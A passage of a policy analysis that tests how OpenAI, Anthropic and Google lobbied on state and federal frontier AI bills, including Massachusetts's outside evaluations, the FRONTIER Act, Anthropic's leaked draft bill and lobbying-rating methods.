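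The first, second and fourth tests separate the companies. OpenAI supported removing whatever right victims have to sue a careless developer, and the documents offered in return added little. A court could have examined whether the developer had followed its protocol, but only after a catastrophe. The evidence test doesn't separate the companies, because they disagreed about who should pay for a disaster, not about a fact. Both took their positions while the bill was pending, and both were consistent. In 2024, Anthropic had asked California to rely more on liability after a catastrophe, so it could hardly have accepted a bill that removed that liability.

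On May 22, the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, where it had started, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois's other frontier AI bill, SB 315, became law in July and requires an annual outside audit. Both companies say they supported it, so it is much less useful for identifying how they differ.

CNHI reported that legislators amended the bill after requests from the state's emergency management agency, a group called Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The amendments moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the act created no civil liability. They also added transparency requirements and made large developers file disclosure statements and pay fees. The later deadline delayed the bill's protection, while the new requirements strengthened it. Since CNHI credits the four parties together,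 Anthropic may have asked for the delay, the fees or neither.

Under the clause on civil liability, the act gives nobody new grounds to sue, whereas SB 3444 would have taken existing grounds away. Anthropic could therefore have requested the clause without contradicting its opposition to the shield in SB 3444.

How to interpret OpenAI's support for SB 315 depends partly on when the company decided to back the bill. If it did so only after SB 3444 had stalled, its conduct would fit Meckling's account of hedging, in which a company accepts a moderate rule once it can't get the outcome it prefers. If it backed both bills from the start, it may have seen the audit requirement and the liability shield as parts of one bargain. OpenAI's September statement lists SB 315 among the bills it "has supported" but gives no date.

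### Massachusetts's proposal for outside evaluations

Massachusetts has considered several frontier AI texts, so it is easy to analyze the wrong one. CSIS compared other states' bills with S.2630, a separate bill that a committee reported in October 2025. The current proposal is part of H.5576, a House bill on economic development. The Senate replaced the House's text with its own, S.3228 (Massachusetts Legislature, *Amendment S.3228*, 2026). The requirement for outside evaluations comes from an amendment to the Senate's text, printed as S.3224 (Massachusetts Legislature, *Senate No. 3224*, 2026).

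The amendment would make large developers hire outsiders for two different jobs.

| | Compliance audit | Risk evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| What it asks | Did the developer do what the law requires? | How dangerous are the developer's models? |
| What the outsiders can examine | Unredacted documents | Unredacted documents and the most capable models |
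| Who publishes the findings | The developer | The evaluator |

Illinois requires only the compliance audit. A developer with a poor safety framework could pass by following it carefully. An evaluator would have to judge the risk directly, assess whether the developer's risk report was complete and its redactions appropriate, and examine how far the models could automate AI research.

The evaluator couldn't depend on the developer financially, and its payment couldn't depend on the result. But the developer would still choose the evaluator and pay it at market rates unless the state found another source of money, so an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would have a reason to be lenient. The amendment tries to reduce this problem by requiring evaluators to disclose their funding and allowing the attorney general to rate them publicly.

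Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). OpenAI and Google opposed it. *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (Drecksler, 2026) reports, citing an article in The Information, that OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and to Senator Barry Finegold on August 18 and 19, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead.

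OpenAI's main objection was that evaluations would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. This is a serious concern, but the amendment doesn't make a release wait for an evaluation. A developer could release a model the day after one evaluation and have it examined in the next. Ryan also reports that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. Evaluations might still slow a company down by taking up engineers' time or by finding a danger the company felt obliged to fix. OpenAI would need to show how long each delay would last, and the second kind is arguably the purpose of the law.

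Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The comparison is fair about the cost, but it also implies that the Illinois audit doesn't examine the engine, where a catastrophic risk would be.

Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, which would make it hard to know whether a company had complied. The amendment's timetable supports this objection. The evaluations would start as early as January 1, 2027, while the attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to publish standards, which would cover evaluators' qualifications but not testing methods. A request to postpone the evaluations until testing standards existed would pass the second test, but Google's position fails it because the company opposed the whole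 requirement.

OpenAI's September post could mislead someone who hadn't read the amendment. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company had supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. That matches its letters if "audits" means the annual compliance audit, but it omits the evaluations, which OpenAI had asked legislators to drop three weeks earlier. Lehane also says OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments, so that one body could set standards for evaluators' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. The amendment already addresses part of this by letting developers stop evaluators from copying documents or removing them from the building.

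Terms.Law (2026) contrasts OpenAI's "reverse federalism" with Anthropic's strategy of having each state go further than the last. Lehane says that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place", but OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois only six weeks after the Illinois law was signed. If no state may go first, the standard can rise only when Congress acts or several states act together, and OpenAI needs to explain how that would happen.

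The first, second and fourth tests again separate the companies, since OpenAI wanted to remove the evaluations and offered a federal requirement that didn't exist. The evidence test separates them less clearly, because Google's objection has support in the text and OpenAI's main one has little, but Anthropic's praise isn't evidence either. OpenAI passes the consistency test, but only for a reader who knows the difference between an audit and an evaluation.

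The proposal's future is uncertain. The House passed its version 148–2 on July 8 with no frontier AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from both chambers have been trying to agree on a final text since July 30. If they don't agree before the session ends on January 5, 2027, the bill dies. In early December, one of the House negotiators said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills in House-Senate negotiations.

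### What each company stood to gain

OpenAI's positions fit its commercial interests. A liability shield would remove a risk that worries investors, and fewer evaluations would mean lower costs and fewer embarrassing reports. The company would therefore have had reasons to make its arguments even if it didn't believe them, though this doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

Anthropic's positions also have commercial explanations. The company sells itself as the safe choice, and evaluators' public reports would be free advertising if it expected to do better than its competitors. In the *MisAnthropic Statement*, signed in November, critics with very different views of AI accused Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) quoted the statement in *Policy can still work on short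 timelines* the same week they reported Anthropic's stock market debut at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

Anthropic might also gain if the evaluations cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic. In Kennard's model of two companies, the competitor's costs would have to rise by more than twice as much. That could happen if Anthropic already did most of what the amendment requires and its competitors did not. This is less plausible if the main expense is the evaluator's fee, which Google could pay more easily than almost anyone.

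The liability bill seems to be better evidence for Anthropic, because the company opposed a shield that would have protected it too. But a company that thinks its models are less likely than its competitors' to cause a disaster may prefer that every developer be liable for the disasters it causes. And if Anthropic expected the bill to fail anyway, it could get publicity by opposing the bill while giving up little.

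These explanations can't be ruled out, but the Massachusetts amendment would impose a real burden on Anthropic. Outsiders would examine its most capable models every four months, and its risk reports would have to cover models it used internally if they were far ahead of anything it had released. To support the charge of self-serving regulation, critics need an example of a clause that Anthropic sought for its own benefit and at the public's expense. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations is a poor example, but the one-year delay in SB 315 might qualify if Anthropic asked for it.

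Still, that support carries little risk for Anthropic as long as the House's version has no AI provisions. If the negotiators weaken the evaluations in the final weeks, Anthropic's response will be better evidence of its position than its praise in the summer.

### The four California bills OpenAI endorsed

In the same September post, Lehane endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were waiting for Governor Newsom's decision. The table shows whom each bill would bind.

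| Bill | What it would do | Who would have new duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for approving organizations that assess AI risks | A state agency and the organizations |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence | Auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies |
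| AB 1864 | Require gene-synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards | Companies that make DNA or the equipment for it |

Only SB 1119 would clearly place new duties on OpenAI, and it concerns children's safety, not catastrophic risk. Lehane presented the bill as building on protections that ChatGPT already had for teenagers, which makes the endorsement weak evidence on the seventh test. SB 813 and AB 1405 would create the infrastructure for a voluntary system of outside review, according to an article on the California State Senate website, so OpenAI could support both without ever hiring a reviewer.

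California's two bills could still be useful. Google complained that the standards Massachusetts would need didn't exist, and the California bills would help to create some. A list of qualified evaluators would also make it easier for a state to require evaluations later. But OpenAI endorsed a voluntary system in one state within a month of asking another to drop a mandatory one. The two positions are compatible because OpenAI says it prefers federal requirements, but in both states it would have been free to avoid an outside assessment of its models' dangers until Congress acted.

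OpenAI said it had not previously endorsed some of the four bills, but did not name them. Not endorsing a bill is different from opposing it, so an observer shouldn't record a reversal on any of the bills without an earlier letter opposing it. Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities, not to any amendment. OpenAI therefore gets no credit under the fifth test, though faster progress in AI may be a good reason for the company to change its mind.

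The endorsements came too late to help the bills pass the legislature, but they could still have influenced Newsom's decision on each one. Those decisions, recorded on the legislature's website, don't affect how much credit OpenAI deserves for taking a position before he made them.

The same post lists SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI "has supported", but according to Terms.Law, Anthropic was the only major developer to endorse SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, but its support came after the deciding vote, so it fails the eighth test.

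### Shutdown orders and monitors inside labs

On November 18, Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond any of the bills above. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), they would expand incident reporting and require outside testing during a model's training, development and deployment. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Hashim and colleagues also mention independent monitors inside labs.

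Under Newsom's plan, the state could order an emergency shutdown if an AI system posed an imminent danger and its developer couldn't or wouldn't contain it. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Newsom wanted legislators to pass the plan within 30 days, before he left office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on it in January.

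Bills followed on December 7. State senators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The Assure Act would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). An observer should check whether the final text lets the state order a shutdown or only requires developers to plan for one, because a company could praise "shutdown legislation" and mean only the planning requirement.

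Readers can check OpenAI's response against statements it has already made. In September, Lehane wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that governments should agree on when development must slow or stop. If OpenAI opposes California's cap because it wants a federal one, it will be repeating its argument from Massachusetts. It would pass the second test if it accepted the state's cap until a federal one replaced it.

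A cap would be a harder test for Anthropic than the Massachusetts evaluations. Hashim and colleagues mention a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated the company's own development, so a strict limit could hurt Anthropic as much as any competitor, or more. They also quote a New York Times article in which some employees asked whether the company should stop training better models even if competitors continued. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea. If Anthropic also opposed a cap that applied equally to OpenAI and Google, it would need a reason other than the fear of falling behind them.

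## The criteria applied to federal bills and the override of state law

A company that tells Congress it prefers a federal standard may want strong rules for the whole country, or it may want Congress to override the states' rules and put little in their place. The statement fits both aims, so an observer learns more from the text of the federal bill the company supports.

The observer can list companies' duties under state law, then write beside each one what the bill adds and what it cancels. The list should include the date each federal duty starts, since a bill can cancel state rules on the day it becomes law and replace them a year later. It should also include who can update the rules, because a duty that suits today's models may not address the dangers of the next ones.

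A federal bill's effect depends largely on whether its standard is a floor, which leaves states free to require more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Suppose Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor, but under a ceiling its officials might have to wait 12 days longer. A ceiling can still improve protection if Congress sets it above existing state law, though from then on only the federal government can raise it. A bill can also set a ceiling on some subjects and leave the rest to the states.

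### From voluntary federal rules to mandatory ones

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI, which counted 781 state AI bills, proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. Google asked for federal legislation to override state laws that affected frontier models. Anthropic asked for federal testing of models for national security risks and for tighter controls on chip exports, but not for an override of state laws.

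OpenAI's proposal fails the second test because it would have replaced binding state rules with a voluntary arrangement. Few of those rules existed yet, so the proposal would mainly have affected laws that states hadn't passed. California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier AI laws later. Anthropic's comment is weaker evidence than it looks, since a company that doesn't request an override may still welcome one.

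The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025 was a clearer test, because it offered no federal safety duties in exchange. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had urged senators to pass it. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times and proposed a federal transparency standard that could later replace state laws. Anthropic therefore didn't oppose preemption in principle, but wanted the federal law first. House Republican leaders failed to attach another override to the annual defense bill late that year, and President Trump then issued his executive order against state AI laws.

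The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 combined an override of state law with federal duties. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, warned that the draft could cancel three states' laws on frontier developers. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, DLA Piper noted, although several Democrats supported it. In July the draft's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a separate bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act.

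By September, OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules. Lehane told lawmakers that the company supported the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessments, and a large change from the voluntary arrangement it had proposed 18 months earlier. However, CBS News reported support for "parts" of the bill, so an observer shouldn't record an endorsement of the whole.

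### What the FRONTIER Act adds and cancels

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in California's law. Its heavier duties depend on a company's finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has taken in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has taken in over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would therefore have to publish a safety framework under the federal bill, but not under California's law, which has a $500 million revenue test.

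The table compares the bill, as introduced in July, with the strongest state law on each point. The sponsors revised the bill in November, so judging a company's position requires knowing which version the company was addressing.

| Obligation | Strongest state law in force or enacted | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | The same, with minimum contents set by federal rules | Stronger |
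| Incident reports | Within 72 hours in New York, mostly after harm | Within 72 hours, including thefts of model weights and loss of control that hurt nobody | Stronger |
| Audit of compliance | Every year in Illinois | Every year | Similar |
| Outside judgment of whether precautions are adequate | None | At least every six months for very large developers | New |
| Government power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders | New |
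| Maximum penalty | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million for each day of most violations, and $10 million for each day of defying an emergency order | Usually stronger |
| Whistleblower protection | California protects staff who handle critical risks | None, but state protection probably survives | Little change |
| Stricter state rules in future | Allowed | Barred on transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting | Weaker |

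The reporting duty fills the gap in California's law that OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face exposed. The bill lists "loss of control" of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so a company could still dispute whether a particular case qualifies, but it couldn't avoid reporting merely because nobody had died.

The outside assessments go further than Illinois's audit. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations", which would examine very large developers' unredacted records and judge whether their precautions were adequate. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, argues that licensing would attract engineers from AI companies and experts from the insurance industry, and that each organization would build a track record. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's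 Jack Clark, in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them.

The developer would still choose its own assessor, but the assessor could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, which gives it a reason to be strict. But victims of a disaster could sue an assessor only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Under the safety standard, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an assessor could approve a dangerous model that promised large enough benefits.

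Several clauses on the override deserve as much attention as the new duties. The bar on state rules would take effect immediately and, unlike the three-year override in the June draft, has no end date. Large developers would have a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit, and the six-monthly assessments would start up to a year after Commerce had licensed an assessor with room for new clients. For at least some of that time, companies might be free of the state duties but not yet subject to the federal ones. Legislators could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect, and a company that wants one strong standard should have no objection.

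Commerce could also use regulation to raise the thresholds for coverage, but not to lower them. If more efficient methods let developers train a dangerous model with less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The override bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. A court might read "new" as exempting existing laws, though most commentators assume that it wouldn't. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers. State attorneys general could sign up to receive incident and assessment reports and sue over violations, unless the federal government sued first.

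The July text adds more requirements than it cancels when compared with the laws states have already passed. The comparison is closer for a state considering a stricter law, such as Massachusetts. The federal assessments could be less frequent than Massachusetts's proposed evaluations, and the developer, not the evaluator, would publish the results, with redactions. How to weigh the two depends on whether Massachusetts would otherwise pass its proposal and whether many states would follow.

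The bill also has to pass. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of those bills had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees.

OpenAI may support the audits because it is willing to accept a stricter rule in exchange for a uniform one. Lehane had said for over a year that he wanted one national standard, and the bill's assessments would cost OpenAI more than Illinois's annual audit does. But the company may also support them because the bill would free it from the Massachusetts evaluations, which it had opposed in August. Asking whether OpenAI would accept the same assessments as a federal minimum could help distinguish these explanations. Companies could answer that question when they respond to the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors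 call a floor. If a company supports outside assessments only when they come with an override of state law, the override is probably a large part of what it wants.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

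Anthropic's draft would have overridden state rules on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act. Critics complained mainly that it offered too little in return. Hashim (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or to decide what counted as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state rules should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

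The evaluator clause is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the Massachusetts proposal, and the licensing system that Anthropic co-founder Clark helped propose in 2023. Clark's paper wasn't a company position, so this isn't a contradiction, but the paper shows that people at Anthropic knew of a stronger design.

The two federal texts differ most on how the government could stop a dangerous model.

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
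|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, after Commerce petitions it |
| When the halt begins | When the developer receives the order | When the court orders it |
| Weight given to the government's judgment | A court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | None; the court decides every question for itself |
| Harm from the halt | The text doesn't tell the Secretary to weigh it | The court must consider harm to the developer, its users and the public |
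| Who else could halt a model on these grounds | No other federal official | No other agency or official, and no state legislature or court |

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model could soon help someone release a biological weapon, and tells Commerce three days later. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could order the developer to withdraw the model that same day. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to build a case separate from the evaluator's and persuade a judge. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supported SB 1047 and SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He also pointed out that it directed the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use.

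Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to the critics a few days later in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard it against abuse. He compared the process to the one for urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and said the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

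The workplace comparison is accurate but incomplete. Mowshowitz acknowledges that federal safety officials ask a court to stop an imminent danger at a workplace, but adds that a judge can do so at once, without notifying the employer. He also thinks the comparison fails because a workplace accident is limited, while losing control of an AI system might be permanent. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first, with a quick court challenge afterwards.

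Anthropic had some reason to fear abuse. By Mowshowitz's account, the government had already acted against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without a formal process and had done lasting damage to relations with American allies. The FRONTIER Act would create a process, but it would also let the Secretary halt a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment. During that time a court could hear only constitutional objections, so an official who wanted to punish a company could do it a great deal of harm.

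A better clause could meet both concerns by letting an order take effect immediately and giving the developer a court hearing within days. Anthropic's draft instead put the whole delay before an order takes effect, when the public would bear the risk, so it fails the first test when compared with the FRONTIER Act. Compared with enacted state laws, the draft added a federal power to block models, but Calvin thinks its limits on other courts and officials would probably make it harder to stop a model than it is now.

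Commerce could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) also reported this threshold. Cimino said that the figures came from California law, that it was probably time to reconsider them, and that companies would still be liable for smaller harms.

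He was right about the source, but California's law uses the figure mainly to determine which dangers a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft would use it to determine when the government could step in. Mowshowitz accepts that the threshold began as a compromise, and argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack have since strengthened the case for a lower one. The criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act, because its emergency orders depend on the same numbers. According to Politico, Anthropic's draft covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

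Hashim, who wrote one of the harshest reviews, thought the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some places. It had good provisions on companies' security and addressed failures to contain a model and AI systems that automate AI research. An observer should credit those clauses separately, though they wouldn't help much if evaluators were lax and Commerce couldn't act on the evaluators' findings.

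### Comparing the draft with the published framework

For the sixth test, the draft's public counterpart is the Advanced AI Framework, policy proposals Anthropic had published in June. When the draft leaked, a spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals outlined in" the framework and that Congress should act on them.

Cimino gave a more qualified account a few days later. He described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas for a small number of offices, and said it left out some things Anthropic wanted. He also said the company would change the preemption wording to "better match the intentions" of the framework, so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate whether developers could shut down their models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that he had called the existing wording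 "not precise enough".

By Cimino's own description, the private text would have taken more power from the states than the public framework would. That fails the sixth test on preemption. The failure is more serious because Anthropic had praised Massachusetts's proposal for outside evaluations. Its federal draft would have stopped the state from enforcing those evaluations and replaced them with checks by evaluators who certified themselves.

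Anthropic could reply that it backs strong state laws only until a federal law replaces them. Cimino wrote that since 2024 the company had accepted an override only in exchange for "a very strong federal standard", which is consistent with what Amodei wrote in 2025. But the draft didn't follow this principle, because its federal standard for outside evaluation was weaker than the state proposal it would have blocked.

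Amodei gave a third account on December 7, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at talking about safety legislation and that people should now judge them by their actions. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, Amodei said the text wasn't even a first draft of a bill and that some congressional offices had asked to see the framework in legislative language. He admitted that his staff shouldn't have made it look like a complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad. He accepted responsibility, but said he hadn't read the text because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he also said the team had gone beyond its task.

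He contrasted this with SB 1047, for which he had drafted several alternative structures, written most of the company's letter on amendments and called the governor. For a real federal bill, he said, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks in Washington and probably published the text.

Amodei's account may well be true, and it makes the draft weaker evidence of his own beliefs. But the draft was still the company's request, because Anthropic's staff wrote it and gave it to Congress, and the company's spokesperson defended it before the criticism grew. Congressional staff could have copied the clauses into a bill whether or not Amodei had read them. Careless drafting also tends to show which risks the drafters had in mind. Hashim thinks Anthropic, which the government had already targeted, was mainly trying to protect itself.

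Some critics objected to companies drafting legislation at all, and one asked why the head of a private company should be designing American law. Companies have long drafted rules for officials, including a 300-page regulation that one company gave the EPA, and an office that asks for suggested wording may get a better bill. The problem here was that the text was kept secret. Bullock, Calvin and the others found its faults within days of being able to read it, and they might never have seen it without the leak.

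Anthropic's promise to revise the draft deserves some credit because it responds to a specific objection. The observer should check the revised wording against the same table of duties, and in particular whether Massachusetts could enforce its evaluations under it. Cimino promised new wording on preemption but offered only further discussion of blocking models and risk thresholds.

### Amodei's November proposals and the charge of capture

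On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a much stricter federal law. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer that built a much stronger model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

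*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic and noted that Amodei advertised the company's voluntary adoption of some of the measures. By the seventh test, those measures are weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a new burden. The waiting period is stronger evidence because it would bind whichever company was ahead, which for much of 2026 has arguably been Anthropic.

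David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress hasn't adopted any of these proposals. Sacks would also need to identify the clause that helps Anthropic and harms the public.

He could argue that a company of Anthropic's size can afford resident evaluators and repeated testing more easily than a smaller competitor. Some of Amodei's critics online make a related claim, that he wants to suppress the open-source models that compete with Anthropic's. Either argument would depend on which developers the law covered and whether it treated open models differently. A law limited to the few largest developers would not apply to most of Anthropic's smaller competitors.

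The leaked draft fits the idea of capture better than the November plan does, because it would have limited the government's power over Anthropic and prevented the states from filling the gap. It would still count only as attempted capture, since Congress didn't pass it. Safety advocates accused Anthropic in October of asking for too little regulation, and Sacks accused it in November of asking for too much, but these complaints concern different texts, so neither offsets the other. The November plan is an essay rather than a bill. Until Anthropic puts it into legislative language, nobody can tell whether using the power to block training would require a court's approval in advance, as in the draft.

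### What the White House Accord changes

On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

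The Accord can't override state law, but it does make a company's promise to hire an auditor less informative. Before September, a company that supported compulsory audits might have been accepting a new expense. From January, each of the six companies should already be paying for an audit, so its support for a law requiring one will mostly show that it is willing to have competitors do the same. To pass the seventh test, a company would have to accept something beyond the Accord, such as using a government-licensed auditor or letting the auditor publish its findings.

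Audits under the Accord also aren't equivalent to a legal duty under the second test. A company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the White House, which might hurt a firm that sells to the government, but breaking a voluntary promise carries no fine, and a later administration might not care. The main risk is that legislators will see the audits as a reason to drop a bill. That would fit the experiments on voluntary programs by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, which found the strongest effect when membership was broad, as it is in the Accord.

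The Accord could also help the case for legislation. Google opposed the Massachusetts evaluations partly because testing standards didn't exist yet, but it has now agreed to hire an auditor a month before the standards for internal controls are due. An audit of controls is easier than a test of a model's dangers, so Google isn't contradicting itself. Still, if six companies can find auditors in three months, they will find it harder to argue that a law must wait years for an auditing industry to develop. In January, observers can check whom each company hired, what the auditors may examine and whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

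## Rating companies and checking the ratings

A rating combines many judgments about a company into one number or grade. Someone comparing hundreds of companies needs that kind of summary. It is less necessary for frontier AI, where there are only a few developers and perhaps a dozen important bills. To produce a grade, a rater has to decide how far supporting one bill makes up for weakening another, and readers of the grade can't see that decision.

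The eight tests are especially hard to combine into one score because four are about amendments and four are about companies. If a company proposes a good amendment for selfish reasons, its average could look like that of a company that did moderately well on every test. Many results are also blank, which an average doesn't show.

### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

The most developed rating method comes from climate policy. InfluenceMap, a nonprofit think tank, runs a platform called LobbyMap, which covered about 600 companies and 300 trade associations in September 2024. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* describes these steps:

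1. Staff collect public evidence of what a company wants, such as comments to regulators, statements by its chief executive, financial filings and press reports.
2. They sort the evidence by topic, such as carbon taxes, and by type of source.
3. They score each item from −2, for opposing a policy, to +2, for strongly supporting it or asking for a stronger one. Support with conditions that would seriously weaken the policy scores −1.
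4. Software averages the scores. Comments to regulators and statements by top managers count most, specific policies count more than general statements, and recent evidence counts more than old. Evidence more than five years old drops out.
5. Staff score trade associations in the same way, and each association's score affects its members' ratings.
6. The company receives a grade from A+ to F.

In step 3, staff compare the company's position on a specific proposal with the government's original version, before industry has had much influence on it. For broader questions, they compare the company's position with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. InfluenceMap argues that these standards keep its own opinions out of the scores. AI policy has no body with the IPCC's authority, so a rater of AI companies would have to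 rely more on a bill's first version, which may include duties that the sponsor expects to give up in negotiations.

For each association, InfluenceMap estimates how close the company is to it and how powerful it is. A seat on the board strengthens the link, while public disagreement with the association's position weakens it. An older page from InfluenceMap gives the formula for combining the scores:

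overall rating = company's own score × (1 − W) + associations' score × W

W is between 0 and 1 and depends on the number, closeness and importance of the company's associations. Suppose a company scores 70 out of 100 by itself and its associations score 32. If W is 0.2, the company's overall rating is about 62, which InfluenceMap would call mixed. If W is 0.6, the rating falls to about 47, in the range it calls increasingly obstructive.

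Under this method, every member is held partly responsible for an association's lobbying, even without evidence that the member agreed with it. That makes it harder for a company to leave unpopular requests to an association, but a company that opposed the lobbying internally and was overruled also loses points unless it makes its disagreement public.

LobbyMap can't capture private meetings or undisclosed payments, and InfluenceMap doesn't try to estimate whether a company changed a policy. When staff find no evidence from one type of source, the software spreads that source's weight over the other sources on the same topic. Companies therefore aren't penalized for silence, but a single letter may count for a lot. InfluenceMap also measures how actively each company lobbies, and doesn't score the positions of companies that lobby very little. Raters of AI companies could usefully copy that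 rule.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades policy engagement

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades nine AI companies in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Policy engagement is one of the index's 37 indicators, and one of ten in the area called information sharing.

The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey. They summarized the findings on each company for each indicator and gave the summaries to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the companies in the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

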